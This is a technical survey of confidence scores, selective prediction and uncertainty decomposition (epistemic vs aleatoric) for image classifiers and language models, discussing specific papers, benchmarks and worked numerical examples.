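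Disagreement can also be measured with less computation by using checkpoints, which are copies of a single network saved during training. Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, compares the checkpoints' predicted labels with the final network's. An image whose label keeps changing gets a high uncertainty score, and some checkpoints can be given more weight than others. Because the checkpoints all come from one training run, disagreement among the late ones shows how unstable the prediction is around one solution, while the members of an ensemble reach different solutions.

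Checkpoints have an advantage when training has to protect the privacy of the people in the data. Differential privacy limits how much any one training example can influence the model, usually by adding noise during training. Each extra network trained on the same data uses part of a fixed privacy budget, so ensemble members need more noise. Checkpoints use no extra budget. In Rabanser's tests with differential privacy, checkpoints came closest to the best possible curve. In the same tests, giving each ensemble member its own share of the data made the ensemble worse.

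### Learned scores and stored examples

Developers can also train a second model to predict whether the classifier is right. They run the classifier on labelled images it did not see in training, record which answers are wrong, and fit the second model to those records. The images have to be new because a network is often right on nearly all of its training images, which leaves few errors to learn from. The second model's input is usually the feature vector, the list of numbers the network computes just before its logits.

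A system can also compare the feature vector with stored ones. If the network labels an image "dog" but its features lie far from those of correctly labelled dogs, the label is suspect. *ShiftGuard* uses the distance to the average of the stored examples in the predicted class. Other methods use the distance to the nearest stored examples.

*Leveraging Data to Say No* (Sarkar, Li and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to vision-language models, which can describe a picture in free text. Captions don't come from a fixed list of classes, so there is no softmax over all possible answers. A simple substitute uses a separate model such as CLIP, which maps images and texts to vectors and places matching pairs close together. The score is the similarity between the image's vector and the caption's.

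This similarity has two weaknesses. The vectors for one concept vary a lot, and the same similarity may indicate a good match for one concept but a poor match for another. Sarkar and colleagues address the first by finding the stored images most similar to the new one and averaging their captions' vectors, with more weight on the closer matches. The method compares the model's caption with this average, which stands in for the unknown correct caption. To address the second weakness, it scores the model's caption relative to plausible wrong ones, such as "a girl walking a cat" for a picture of a girl walking a dog. Neither step needs training, and in their tests the method beat plain similarity on captioning, image-text matching and fine-grained classification.

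### Training a network to reject

All these scores work with an ordinary classifier, but *SelectiveNet* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2019) trains prediction and rejection together. A second output of the network determines whether to keep each prediction. Training minimizes the average loss on the kept examples, plus a penalty if coverage falls below a chosen target. Without the penalty, the network could lower its loss by keeping almost nothing. A third output, used only during training, classifies every example, so the network also learns from the ones it rejects. The paper reports better risk-coverage curves than those from thresholding an ordinary network's confidence.

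Two later methods train the network with an extra "abstain" class. Deep Gamblers gives the network a reduced reward for selecting that class. Self-adaptive training gradually replaces doubtful training labels with the network's own predictions.

Training with any of these methods changes both the classifier and the score, so either could explain a better curve. In 2023, Feng and colleagues separated the two effects by training networks with methods such as SelectiveNet and Deep Gamblers, discarding the rejection mechanism, and ranking the predictions by maximum softmax probability. This ranking worked better than the original mechanisms, which suggests that the earlier gains came from a stronger classifier. *Selective Prior Synchronization via SYNC Loss* (2026) builds on this finding by bringing the softmax score into SelectiveNet's training while keeping the rejection output.

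### How the scores compare

By the early 2020s, four research fields were studying how to detect a classifier's failures, each with its own metrics and baselines. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) argued for a common test. They also criticized experiments in which every failure comes from an image of an unknown class, since real classifiers also fail on unfamiliar images of classes they know. In their large comparison, no method consistently beat the maximum softmax probability. Pugnana and colleagues (2024) compared 18 methods on 44 datasets of images and tabular data. They found that no single method was best and that the choice depended on what the user wanted.

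Two studies from 2026 tested whether distance to stored examples helps find errors. *ShiftGuard* compared five scores on one network with 92.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Maximum softmax probability and entropy each had an AUROC of 0.923, and a logistic regression combining the two came within 0.001 of that. Distance alone had an AUROC of 0.822, and adding it to the regression lowered the AUROC from about 0.923 to 0.881. With a 5% cap on the error rate and 1,000 calibration images, entropy kept 84.8% of the test images, and the regression that included distance kept 80.6%.

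The fall from 0.923 to 0.881 when the distance was added is probably due as much to the fitting as to the distance, because an extra input should not hurt a model that is free to ignore it. Logistic regression is fitted to give accurate probabilities rather than the best ranking, and this one had only 76 errors to learn from. The study also covers only one dataset and one training run.

Shin and Kim (2026) combine the signals more carefully in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*. They first remove from each feature vector the directions in which the training images vary most, because these mostly separate the classes and the softmax score already reflects them. They use what remains to measure the distance to the 100th-nearest stored example of the predicted class. They then convert the distance and the softmax score to percentiles and combine their logarithms. They choose the single weight in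 this combination to maximize AUROC on ordinary ImageNet images.

They called the result CANARY and compared it with 19 existing scores on 77 test sets of corrupted or unusual images. The table shows the average AUROC for three networks.

| Score | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-B | EfficientNet-B4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.854 | 0.853 | 0.832 |
| Trust Score (distance to predicted class against nearest other class) | 0.826 | 0.836 | 0.807 |
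| Deep kNN (distance to nearest examples of any class) | 0.494 | 0.525 | 0.684 |
| CANARY | 0.855 | 0.858 | 0.841 |

On two of the networks, distance to the nearest examples of any class was about as good as chance at finding errors. This distance measures whether an image is unfamiliar, but a wolf that looks like a typical husky is close to many stored examples and still gets the wrong label. The maximum softmax probability ranked first or second by E-AURC among the 19 existing scores on all three networks. CANARY did better on all three, though by less than 0.01 in AUROC, and its gain was largest on the network whose softmax score was weakest. Across five networks, CANARY matched or beat the softmax score by E-AURC in 382 of 385 combinations of network and test set.

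Shin and Kim attribute the improvement to a "blind spot" in the softmax score, which responds to small changes in the features along only one of 768 directions. But this is true of any smooth score that reduces 768 features to one number, including theirs. The experiments are a better argument for the method and support a small but dependable gain.

### The gap to the best possible curve

None of these scores comes close to the best ordering, which keeps every right answer before any wrong one. Rabanser and Papernot try to explain why. They define the gap at coverage $c$ as the accuracy under the best ordering minus the accuracy the system actually achieves on the outputs it keeps. The area under the gap is the E-AURC. They bound the measured gap by five terms:

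$$\hat\Delta(c) \le \varepsilon_{\text{noise}} + \varepsilon_{\text{model}} + \varepsilon_{\text{rank}} + \varepsilon_{\text{sample}} + \varepsilon_{\text{other}}.$$

The first term is label noise, the errors that even the best possible classifier would make on the kept inputs. The second is model limits, the additional errors the network makes on those inputs compared with that classifier. The third is ranking error, the accuracy lost because the score does not keep the inputs the network is most likely to get right. The fourth is sampling noise, which comes from measuring on a finite test set. It shrinks with the square root of the test set's size, so four times as many test cases halve it. The last term covers imperfect optimisation, where training stops short of the best weights, and differences between the training and test data.

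Consider a network tested on 100 images. It is always right on 60 clear images. On 30 ambiguous ones, it picks the most probable label, which is right 70% of the time. It is always wrong on the other 10, which are tricky but which a better network would always get right. The network therefore gets 81 images right, and someone who knew which ones could keep 80 without an error. Without that knowledge, the best possible score would keep the 60 clear images and 20 of the ambiguous ones, for an accuracy of 92.5%. If the actual score keeps 56 clear, 16 ambiguous and 8 tricky images, the accuracy is 84%.

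Ranking error accounts for 8.5 of the gap's 16 percentage points (92.5% minus 84%). No score can eliminate the other 7.5 points, because no one can know in advance which predictions on ambiguous images will be right.

In the bound, label noise contributes 6 points (30% of the 16 ambiguous images kept), model limits contribute 10 (the 8 tricky images kept), and ranking error adds 8.5. They total 24.5 points, well above the actual gap of 16. The excess arises because the tricky images count once as a failure of the model and again as a failure of the ranking. In fact, the first two terms always add up to the selective risk, which can't be smaller than the gap. The bound is therefore useful as a list of possible causes, but it does not divide the gap into shares. (This follows the paper's verbal description of model limits. Its printed formula compares the chance that the prediction is right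 with the chance that the label is 1, and can be large even for a perfect classifier.)

The experiments vary the causes in turn. On an artificial task with two interlocking crescents of points, more noise and simpler models both widened the gap. To test real label noise, Rabanser and Papernot used versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 that human annotators had relabelled. The curves fell further on the images with the most labelling disagreement. Images that confuse people may also be harder for a network to learn, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of noise that no model could remove.

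They also tested two sizes of Gemma 3, Google's open language model, on multiple-choice questions, using the probability of the first answer token as the score. On MMLU, a general knowledge test, accuracy rose from 59.6% with 4 billion parameters to 74.5% with 12 billion, and E-AURC fell from 0.107 to 0.082. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, accuracy rose from 56.2% to 68.9% and E-AURC fell from 0.114 to 0.091. They conclude that a more capable model narrows the gap.

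The larger model makes fewer mistakes, but its probabilities are no better at finding them than the small model's. Cattelan and Silva's normalized AURC, which corrects for accuracy, is 0.35 for the small model and 0.37 for the large one on MMLU, and 0.35 for both on ARC-Challenge.

Rabanser and Papernot also split the MMLU questions by how well people and language models agreed on the answers. The 4-billion-parameter model's E-AURC was 0.018 on the easiest quarter and 0.316 on the noisiest. Accuracy also affects this comparison, but a random score's E-AURC never exceeds about 0.37 on a large test set, so the model's confidence was not much better than random on the noisiest questions.

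### Why calibration rarely helps

Many developers improve confidence scores by calibrating them. If a network is right only 70% of the time when it reports 90% confidence, a calibration method changes the 90% to 70%. But if the method applies the same strictly increasing function to every score, the ranking doesn't change, so neither do the outputs kept at any given coverage or the risk-coverage curve. Rescaling can still help a gate that compares probabilities with a threshold set by the penalties for errors and rejections, as in Chow's rule, but only by changing how far down the ranking outputs are accepted.

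Temperature scaling, the most common calibration method, is a slight exception. It divides all logits by a number $T$ before the softmax. This never changes the order of the classes for a single image. But it can change the order of two images ranked by top probability, because that probability depends on all the logits. This can happen only when there are more than two classes. Rabanser and Papernot give an example with logits of $(-2,-3,-3)$ for one image and $(0,-0.1,-3)$ for another. At $T=1$ the top probabilities are 0.576 and 0.512. At $T=3$ they are 0.411 and 0.428, so the second image ranks first.

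They argue that such swaps are rare because two images tie only at isolated temperatures. This doesn't quite follow, because the new order can hold over a wide range of temperatures after the tie. Their measurements are more convincing. They trained three kinds of network on CIFAR-100 and averaged the results over five runs. The figures below come from Rabanser's thesis, which includes this work. The second number in each cell is the expected calibration error, the average difference between confidence and accuracy after grouping predictions by confidence.

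| Method (E-AURC / calibration error) | Small CNN | ResNet-18 | WideResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.086 / 0.142 | 0.033 / 0.052 | 0.031 / 0.066 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.085 / 0.008 | 0.033 / 0.045 | 0.032 / 0.050 |
| Self-adaptive training | 0.081 / 0.116 | 0.028 / 0.034 | 0.028 / 0.046 |
| Ensemble of five | 0.065 / 0.019 | 0.026 / 0.026 | 0.026 / 0.030 |

On the small network, temperature scaling removed about 94% of the calibration error but left the E-AURC almost unchanged. The ensemble lowered the E-AURC by 24%, 21% and 16% on the three networks. It can do this because the other networks add new information about each image, which changes how the images are ranked. Part of the drop may come from higher accuracy, since averaging also corrects some predicted labels.

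Other studies have found small gains from temperature scaling, so the benefit depends on the network. Histogram binning, another calibration method, gives all the scores within a range the same value, which erases their order. Le-Coz and colleagues, whose 2024 results Rabanser and Papernot cite, found that it consistently lowered AUROC, as did methods that rescale each class separately. In the Pap smear study, calibration error and AURC moved in opposite directions on the same predictions. A lower calibration error is therefore not evidence that a system will catch more of its mistakes.

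### Can a model predict its own errors?

Calibration can change the ranking if it treats groups of inputs differently. Suppose a network reports 90% confidence for night-time photographs but is right on 70% of them, and reports 85% for daytime photographs and is right on 85%. A gate will keep the night-time answers first, even though they are less accurate. Lowering their confidence to 70% corrects the order. A model is multicalibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy within every one of a large set of groups, which may overlap.

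A second model that learned to recognise the night-time photographs could predict the network's errors better than the network's own confidence does. Gollakota and colleagues proved in 2025 that this connection is general. For suitably matched collections, a second model can gain a substantial advantage in predicting the loss only if the first is noticeably miscalibrated on some group, and the reverse also holds. They define the advantage as a difference in squared error:

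$$\text{Adv} = E[(\ell - s)^2] - E[(\ell - q)^2],$$

where $\ell$ is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, $s$ is the network's own estimate of its chance of error, and $q$ is the second model's estimate.

Rabanser and Papernot use this result to bound the ranking error by $\sqrt{2\,\text{Adv}}$, where $\text{Adv}$ is the largest advantage that any model in a chosen family can gain. The bound is loose, since an advantage of 0.005 allows a ranking error of 10 percentage points. Their proof also omits a factor of one over the coverage. Including it would make the bound ten times weaker at 10% coverage.

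A large advantage may only show poor calibration, although they also write that it proves the ranking is poor. The model described earlier, which reports 99% for every right answer and 98% for every wrong one, ranks its answers perfectly. Yet if it errs 30% of the time, a second model that identified the errors exactly would cut the squared error from 0.29 to zero.

To test the idea, they trained a ResNet-18 on 80% of the training images and used the other 20% to train a second, small network that predicts errors from the ResNet's 512 features. On CIFAR-10, the second network's advantage hardly changed during training. On CIFAR-100, it grew substantially for the ordinary classifier, with or without temperature scaling, but stayed about level for self-adaptive training and the ensemble. On StanfordCars, which contains photographs of 196 car models, the second network had little to gain only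 with the ensemble. The published curves plot the change in advantage since the first pass through the data, so a flat curve does not prove that the advantage was zero. Still, the ordering agrees with the E-AURC results on CIFAR-100, where the ensemble did best and temperature scaling barely helped.

A developer with some spare labelled data can run the same test on any classifier. If the second model ranks the errors on a separate test set better than the classifier's own confidence does, the gate can use the second model's estimate as the score.

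## Should the decision rest on epistemic uncertainty or on the total chance of error?

If the goal is to have few errors among the outputs that are kept, the decision should rest on total uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty is instead useful for finding inputs where better knowledge would improve the answer. The choice often matters less in practice than in theory, because the usual estimates of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty tend to rise and fall together.

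### Splitting the total

To split total uncertainty, a system needs more than one prediction for each input. Bayesian learning provides a range of possible models, weighted by plausibility. A deep ensemble roughly approximates this by treating each trained network as an equally plausible model. Let $p_\theta$ be the class probabilities under model $\theta$, let $E_\theta$ denote the average over models, and let $\bar p = E_\theta[p_\theta]$.

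Franc and Paplham define the epistemic part of uncertainty as expected regret. Regret is the loss of the system's prediction minus the loss of the prediction it would make if it knew which model was true. The aleatoric part is the loss that would remain with that knowledge, so the two parts add up to the total by definition. The formulas for both parts depend on the loss function.

| Loss | Total | Aleatoric part | Epistemic part |
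|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | $\text{Var}(y)$ | $E_\theta[\text{Var}(y\mid\theta)]$ | $\text{Var}_\theta(E[y\mid\theta])$ |
| 0/1 (right or wrong) | $1-\max \bar p$ | $1-E_\theta[\max p_\theta]$ | $E_\theta[\max p_\theta]-\max\bar p$ |
| Cross-entropy | $H(\bar p)$ | $E_\theta[H(p_\theta)]$ | $H(\bar p)-E_\theta[H(p_\theta)]$ |

Squared error applies to numerical predictions, and its epistemic part is the variance of the models' predictions around their average. Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the predicted probability of the true label. Its total uncertainty is the entropy $H$ of the averaged probabilities, and its epistemic part is the mutual information between the label and the model, the amount one would expect to learn about the label by finding out which model is true. This entropy-based split is the most widely used of the three.

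Suppose an ensemble of two networks chooses between two labels. For input A, each network gives the labels probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45. For input B, one network gives 0.9 and 0.1, and the other gives 0.2 and 0.8. The averages are 0.55 and 0.45 for both inputs, so the ensemble chooses the same label each time, with an estimated 45% chance of error.

Finding out which network is right would leave the chance of error for A at 0.45. For B, it would lower the chance of error to 0.1 if the first network is right, or to 0.2 if the second one is (after switching to the other label). The average for B is 0.15, so under 0/1 loss the epistemic part is 0 for A and 0.45 − 0.15 = 0.30 for B. Under cross-entropy, the total is 0.99 bits for both inputs, and the epistemic part is 0 for A and 0.40 bits for B.

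The losses do not always agree like this. If one network gives "cat" a probability of 95% and the other gives it 55%, both predict the same label, and knowing which network is right would not prevent any errors. The epistemic part is then zero under 0/1 loss, but the mutual information is 0.17 bits because that knowledge would change the predicted probability. Mutual information is therefore an imperfect measure of how many errors more knowledge would prevent.

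### Which score suits which aim

With limited training data, Chow's rule and its variants rank inputs by total uncertainty, which minimizes the expected loss. A gate based on epistemic uncertainty alone can do much worse. For a third input, C, nine of ten networks are certain of one label and the tenth is certain of the other.

| Input | Total | Aleatoric part | Epistemic part |
|---|---|---|---|
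| A | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |

If the gate can keep only one output, ranking by total uncertainty means keeping C, which has a 10% chance of error, while ranking by epistemic uncertainty means keeping A, which has a 45% chance. An epistemic gate would even keep a prediction of a fair coin toss, as long as all the networks gave heads a probability of 50%.

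The ranking changes if the aim is to decide where to collect more data. Full knowledge would cut the expected error by 30 percentage points for B, by 10 for C and by nothing for A. B should come first, although its total uncertainty is no higher than A's. (Full knowledge is an ideal, and a particular expert or second model may not have it.)

Franc and Paplham turn this second aim into a rejection rule. The system's penalty is its regret when it predicts and a fixed amount $\delta$ when it rejects. The best strategy is to make the usual Bayesian prediction and keep it if the epistemic part is at most $\delta$. With $\delta = 0.2$, the rule keeps A and C and rejects B. Chow's rule with the same rejection penalty keeps only C.

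The proof has two steps. Suppose first that the set of kept inputs is fixed. The loss of the fully informed prediction does not depend on what the system predicts, so minimizing regret on these inputs is the same as minimizing expected loss, and the usual Bayesian prediction does this. Second, with that prediction, the average penalty for keeping an input is the epistemic part of its expected loss and the penalty for rejecting it is $\delta$, so the system should choose whichever is smaller.

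They tested the rule on artificial data. In each trial they drew a random cubic curve, generated noisy points from it, and fitted a Bayesian model that used the correct kind of curve and noise level. The noise was larger on one side of the curve than the other. They ranked the predictions by epistemic uncertainty, by total uncertainty, and by noise alone, then averaged the results over 3,000 trials for each size of training set.

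Epistemic uncertainty did best at every training set size. With few training points, total uncertainty did nearly as well, because epistemic uncertainty made up most of it. As the training set grew, noise came to make up most of the total, and total uncertainty did no better than the noise score.

However, the measure of success was the average regret on the kept inputs, and the epistemic score is by definition the expected regret, so with a correct model it must perform best. If the measure had been ordinary loss, total uncertainty would have performed best for the same reason. The experiment shows how large the difference can be in a case where everything can be calculated exactly, but it is not evidence that users should care about regret. Franc and Paplham leave real tasks, where the epistemic part can only be approximated, to later work.

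### Can the two parts be told apart?

The choice between the scores makes little practical difference if they rank inputs in the same order. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) tested this for 19 uncertainty methods on CIFAR-10 and 18 of them on ImageNet. The entropy-based split into aleatoric and epistemic parts applies to twelve of the methods, because they produce several predictions per image or a distribution over predictions. The rank correlation between the two parts was between 0.78 and 0.99 for all twelve on ImageNet, and at least 0.93 for eleven of them on CIFAR-10.

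Some correlation is natural, because ambiguous images are also rarer in ImageNet's training data, so a network knows less about them. Mucsányi and colleagues estimated how much by comparing the models' epistemic estimates with the disagreement among human annotators, and found correlations of at most 0.45. The natural correlation is probably higher, since a few annotators per image measure ambiguity only roughly, which weakens the measured correlation, but it is unlikely to explain values near 0.99. With a correlation that high, a gate based on the epistemic part and one based on the total would keep almost the same images.

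Mucsányi and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.15 between an ordinary network's own uncertainty and the Mahalanobis score, which measures how far an image's features lie from those of the training classes. The Mahalanobis score was the best at separating normal images from corrupted ones, their test of epistemic uncertainty, and it was unrelated to annotator disagreement. Its success was partly due to tuning on the same kind of corruption, and its lead disappeared when the corruption was one level more severe.

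The same Mahalanobis score was the worst at choosing which normal images to keep. Mucsányi and colleagues measured the area under the curve of accuracy against coverage, where higher is better. Every other method scored above 0.91, most of them within 0.03 of each other, and the Mahalanobis score was well below them. This result fits the argument from inputs A and C, although distance from the training data is only one possible stand-in for epistemic uncertainty.

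Two other methods, which train a network to output a distribution over class probabilities, had the highest AUROC for detecting errors. They lost this advantage on the accuracy-coverage curve because their networks were less accurate. The benchmark covers only image classification with plenty of training data, and epistemic uncertainty may be easier to isolate in models trained on little data.

Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026) show in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* that epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty are hard to separate partly because of arithmetic. Suppose two networks give an average probability of 95% to one of two labels. The total entropy is 0.29 bits. The networks disagree most if one gives 100% and the other 90%, which makes the epistemic part 0.05 bits, or 18% of the total. With ten networks, nine could give 100% and one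 50%, and the epistemic part could reach 65%. With twenty, nineteen could give 100% and one 0%, and all of the uncertainty could be epistemic. When a small ensemble is confident on average, its uncertainty is therefore measured as mostly aleatoric, whatever the real source.

In experiments on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the epistemic share of total uncertainty rose with the number of networks and fell as the networks grew larger, to about 20% for the largest. Larger networks are more confident, so more of their predictions fall in the range where the limit applies. Christensen and colleagues do not think this is the only cause of the decline. They also found that aleatoric uncertainty was often better than epistemic uncertainty at detecting images from classes missing from the training data, although epistemic uncertainty ought to be better at this.

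Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty may be easier to separate with a model designed for the purpose. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) describes one that estimates epistemic uncertainty from the variance of an ensemble and learns aleatoric uncertainty separately. The epistemic estimate tracked the model's errors, while the aleatoric estimate tracked disagreement among people, though only on datasets whose labels recorded it.

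### Disagreement between language models

A language model can give the same wrong answer every time. Repeated sampling then shows no uncertainty, but other models may answer differently. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) uses this disagreement between models to build uncertainty scores from the text of the answers alone.

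One method estimates a model's aleatoric uncertainty as the average dissimilarity between its own answers. It estimates total uncertainty as the average dissimilarity between the model's answers and those from a pool of similar models, then subtracts the aleatoric part to get the epistemic part. It measures similarity by converting each answer to a vector that represents its meaning and comparing the vectors.

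For example, suppose two answers have similarity 1 if they agree and 0 if they differ. If a model always names Sydney as the capital of Australia and the pool always names Canberra, the aleatoric part is 0 and the total is 1, so all of the uncertainty is epistemic. Now suppose the model says Canberra six times in ten and Sydney four times. Two of its own answers differ with probability 0.48, which is the aleatoric part, and one of its answers differs from the pool's with probability 0.40, which is the total. The epistemic part is therefore −0.08. Mutual information can never be negative, so this split doesn't measure the same quantity as the entropy-based one, though the idea is similar.

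Hamidieh and colleagues tested the scores on five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and ten tasks, including question answering, arithmetic, translation and summarization. A larger language model judged which answers were right. Total uncertainty had the lowest AURC on all ten tasks. The table shows some of these tasks, with results averaged over the five models. The last column is the average error rate, which serves as the random baseline.

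| Task | Aleatoric | Epistemic | Total | Random score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA (questions in a conversation) | 0.026 | 0.016 | 0.011 | 0.05 |
| HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts) | 0.304 | 0.257 | 0.206 | 0.37 |
| TriviaQA (trivia questions) | 0.254 | 0.343 | 0.208 | 0.42 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.391 | 0.441 | 0.335 | 0.47 |
| XSum (one-sentence news summaries) | 0.681 | 0.759 | 0.609 | 0.77 |
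| Average of all ten tasks | 0.315 | 0.364 | 0.268 | 0.40 |

The epistemic part alone was worse than the aleatoric part on seven of the ten tasks, and on news summaries it was barely better than a random score. Epistemic and total uncertainty use the same answers, two from each model, and differ only in that the epistemic part subtracts the model's inconsistency with itself. Comparing them therefore shows the effect of removing this inconsistency, which is a useful sign of error. The subtraction may also add noise because it relies on a single pair of the model's own answers.

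At 90% coverage, total uncertainty gave the highest accuracy on four tasks and tied with the aleatoric part on another, while the epistemic part was best on three and the aleatoric part on two. At 80% coverage, total uncertainty was best on eight. The area is probably the more reliable comparison, because the tests used only about 100 questions per task and many of these differences are a point or less.

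Epistemic uncertainty was more useful for checking confident answers. Among the 5% of answers with the lowest aleatoric uncertainty, the wrong ones had clearly higher epistemic uncertainty than the right ones. Filtering by total uncertainty can catch some of these confident errors, which repeated sampling misses. When GPT-4o (2024) answered short factual questions, the AUROC rose from 0.59 with aleatoric uncertainty alone to 0.70 with total uncertainty.

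Comparing models works best when a question has one right answer and the models phrase it similarly. Epistemic uncertainty predicted errors less well on tasks where different models succeeded on different questions, because a correct answer often differed from the other models' wrong answers. Two good summaries of the same article can also differ a lot in content. The method also cannot detect a mistake that all the models make, which is more likely if they were trained on the same data.

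### Objections to the entropy-based split

Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, argue that mutual information is a poor measure of epistemic uncertainty. They consider an event with two outcomes, such as the toss of a possibly biased coin. A learner who finds every probability of heads from 0 to 1 equally plausible knows as little as possible, so its epistemic uncertainty should be at its maximum. Its mutual information is only 0.28 bits, and the remaining 0.72 bits of its total uncertainty are counted as aleatoric. The maximum of 1 bit goes to a learner who knows that the coin always lands on the same side but not which side, even though this learner knows more about the coin.

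Wimmer and colleagues argue that equally precise knowledge should have equal epistemic uncertainty. Their second example compares two equally wide ranges for the probability of heads, with every value in each range equally likely. The formula gives an epistemic part of 0.039 bits for the range 0.30 to 0.70 and 0.043 bits for 0.45 to 0.85 (the paper prints 0.08). The difference is small, but it grows as the range moves towards certainty, and for 0.60 to 1 the epistemic part is 0.068 bits.

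They also state that mutual information can violate a third requirement, that epistemic uncertainty should grow when a belief becomes more spread out around the same average. This part is mistaken. Mutual information is total entropy minus the average entropy of the individual models. Total entropy depends only on the average, so spreading the belief around the same average does not change it. Because entropy is concave, the spread cannot raise the average entropy of the individual models, so mutual information cannot fall. The paper's example does not test the requirement, because it compares beliefs with different averages, 0.70 and 0.50.

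The requirement also conflicts with the demand that complete ignorance should have the highest score. A completely ignorant learner finds all probabilities of heads equally plausible. Each of these probabilities can be replaced by a mix of certain heads and certain tails in the same proportion, so that 0.7 becomes a 70% chance of certain heads and a 30% chance of certain tails. This spreads the belief without changing its average, and the result is the coin that always lands on the same side. Any measure that strictly grows with spread must therefore give that coin a higher score than complete ignorance.

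One proposed alternative is the variance of each label's probability across models. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) uses this measure and states that it avoids the violations. Variance is indeed the same for these beliefs of equal width. But it is 0.25 for the coin that always lands on the same side and only 0.083 for complete ignorance, so the first objection applies to it as well.

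Franc and Paplham reply that the requirements may not fit the purpose. Under cross-entropy loss, mutual information is exactly the expected regret, so it is the right score for their rejection rule. Learning the bias of the unknown coin would lower the expected loss by 0.28 bits, while learning which side the other coin lands on would lower it by a full bit. Mutual information therefore ranks the two learners correctly by how much they would gain from this knowledge, even if it is a poor measure of how little they know.

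*Subjective Risk Decomposition* (Alamri, Caprio and Brown, 2026) makes a more general version of this reply. It derives many of the published measures from one formula by changing the loss, and concludes that entropy and variance disagree because they correspond to different losses. Someone choosing a measure then has to decide which loss matters, but doesn't need to argue about the properties of an ideal measure.

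The reply does not address another of Wimmer and colleagues' objections, that the aleatoric part is only an estimate and depends on what the model has learned so far. They trained models on between 1% and 100% of the available images. The true amount of noise was the same throughout, yet in three of four cases the aleatoric estimate started high and fell as the training set grew. When a model has little training data, uncertainty caused by the lack of data can thus be counted as noise. A system that treats a large aleatoric part as a sign that a second opinion would be useless could therefore go wrong where the model has learned least. The estimates of total uncertainty were fairly sensible in these experiments, which is another reason to prefer total uncertainty for deciding what to keep.

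Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) agree in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* that the estimates can be poor. They define uncertainty as the expected loss of the best available decision, which gives the same total as before. How much of this uncertainty new data can remove depends on the loss, how the model learns and which data it gets. Mutual information estimates this reduction using data simulated from the model's own predictions, which are poor when the model has seen little data. In some earlier experiments with small training sets, assuming that all the uncertainty would disappear would have been more accurate than using mutual information.

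### What more knowledge can remove

More training data also does not always remove epistemic uncertainty, so the common description of it as the part that more data would remove is too simple. Suppose the right label for a scan depends on whether the scanner produces mirror images, and nothing in the training cases shows whether it does. Two models that make opposite assumptions will keep disagreeing however many such cases they see, but checking the scanner's settings would settle the question. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) uses a construction of this type to prove that epistemic uncertainty cannot always be both the mutual information and the part that vanishes with more training data.

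Aleatoric uncertainty is irreducible only for a given set of measurements and a given kind of model. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty together, notes that measuring additional features can reduce the aleatoric part. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) notes that a richer model may also reduce it, by finding structure in what a simpler model treats as noise. If input A is a patient's blood test, more training on blood tests will not lower the 45% chance of error, but a biopsy might. A low epistemic score therefore shows at most that more training of the same kind would not help.

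Both scores are also limited because they come from the models' own predictions. Besides the aleatoric and epistemic parts, the formula of Alamri and colleagues has a third term for how far the average prediction is from the truth, which nobody can calculate without knowing the truth. If every network in an ensemble gives 99% to the same wrong label, the total uncertainty is 0.01 and the epistemic part is 0, so a gate based on either score will keep the wrong prediction. Measuring how often this happens requires labelled cases.

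## How well do language models hold back answers they would get wrong?

On short factual questions, a good confidence score can pick out many of the answers a language model gets wrong, but small models often still fail to meet strict error targets. Using an outside score to choose which answers to reject works about as well as training the model to say "I don't know", and it lets the user change the coverage afterwards. Language model researchers usually call rejection "abstention".

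### Many wordings for one answer

A classifier picks from a fixed list of labels, so the probability of its top label measures its confidence in that answer. A language model can express the same answer in many ways. Asked for the capital of France, it might write "Paris", "It's Paris" or "France's capital is Paris". The model could be certain that the answer is Paris and still give each wording a probability of only one third.

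The simplest score for generated text is the sequence likelihood, the product of the probabilities of all its tokens. In logarithms, for a text $s$ written in response to a question $x$,

$$\log P(s\mid x)=\sum_i \log P(s_i\mid s_{<i},x),$$

where $s_i$ is the $i$-th token and $s_{<i}$ are the tokens before it. Long answers score low whether or not they are right. With a probability of 90% per token, ten tokens have a likelihood of 0.35 and thirty have 0.04. Most studies therefore divide the sum by the number of tokens. This removes the direct penalty for length, but the score still mixes doubt about the answer with doubt about the wording.

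Sampling several answers to the same question and checking whether they agree avoids this problem, as long as the check compares meanings. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, developed the best-known score of this kind, which three of them had introduced in 2023. They sample ten answers and group those that mean the same thing. Two answers belong together if each one implies the other in the context of the question, and a language model makes this judgement. If $p_c$ is the share of answers in group $c$, the semantic entropy is

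$$H=-\sum_c p_c\log p_c.$$

For example, one model sometimes named the KRAS G12C protein as the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, which is right, and sometimes KRAS G12D. If six of ten answers say G12C and four say G12D, the semantic entropy is 0.67. It would be 0 if all ten agreed, however they were worded, and 2.30 if all ten differed. (A version of the score weights the groups by token probabilities instead of counting answers, and performs about as well.)

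The method can group answers incorrectly. When a model dated the launch of a television service to "1998" in one answer and "1 October 1998" in others, the method treated these as different answers and reported high uncertainty, although they were all consistent with the reference answer. Longer texts need an extra step because two biographies of the same person may mention different facts. Farquhar and colleagues split each biography into separate claims, had a model write questions for each claim that the claim would answer, and measured the semantic entropy of new answers to those questions.

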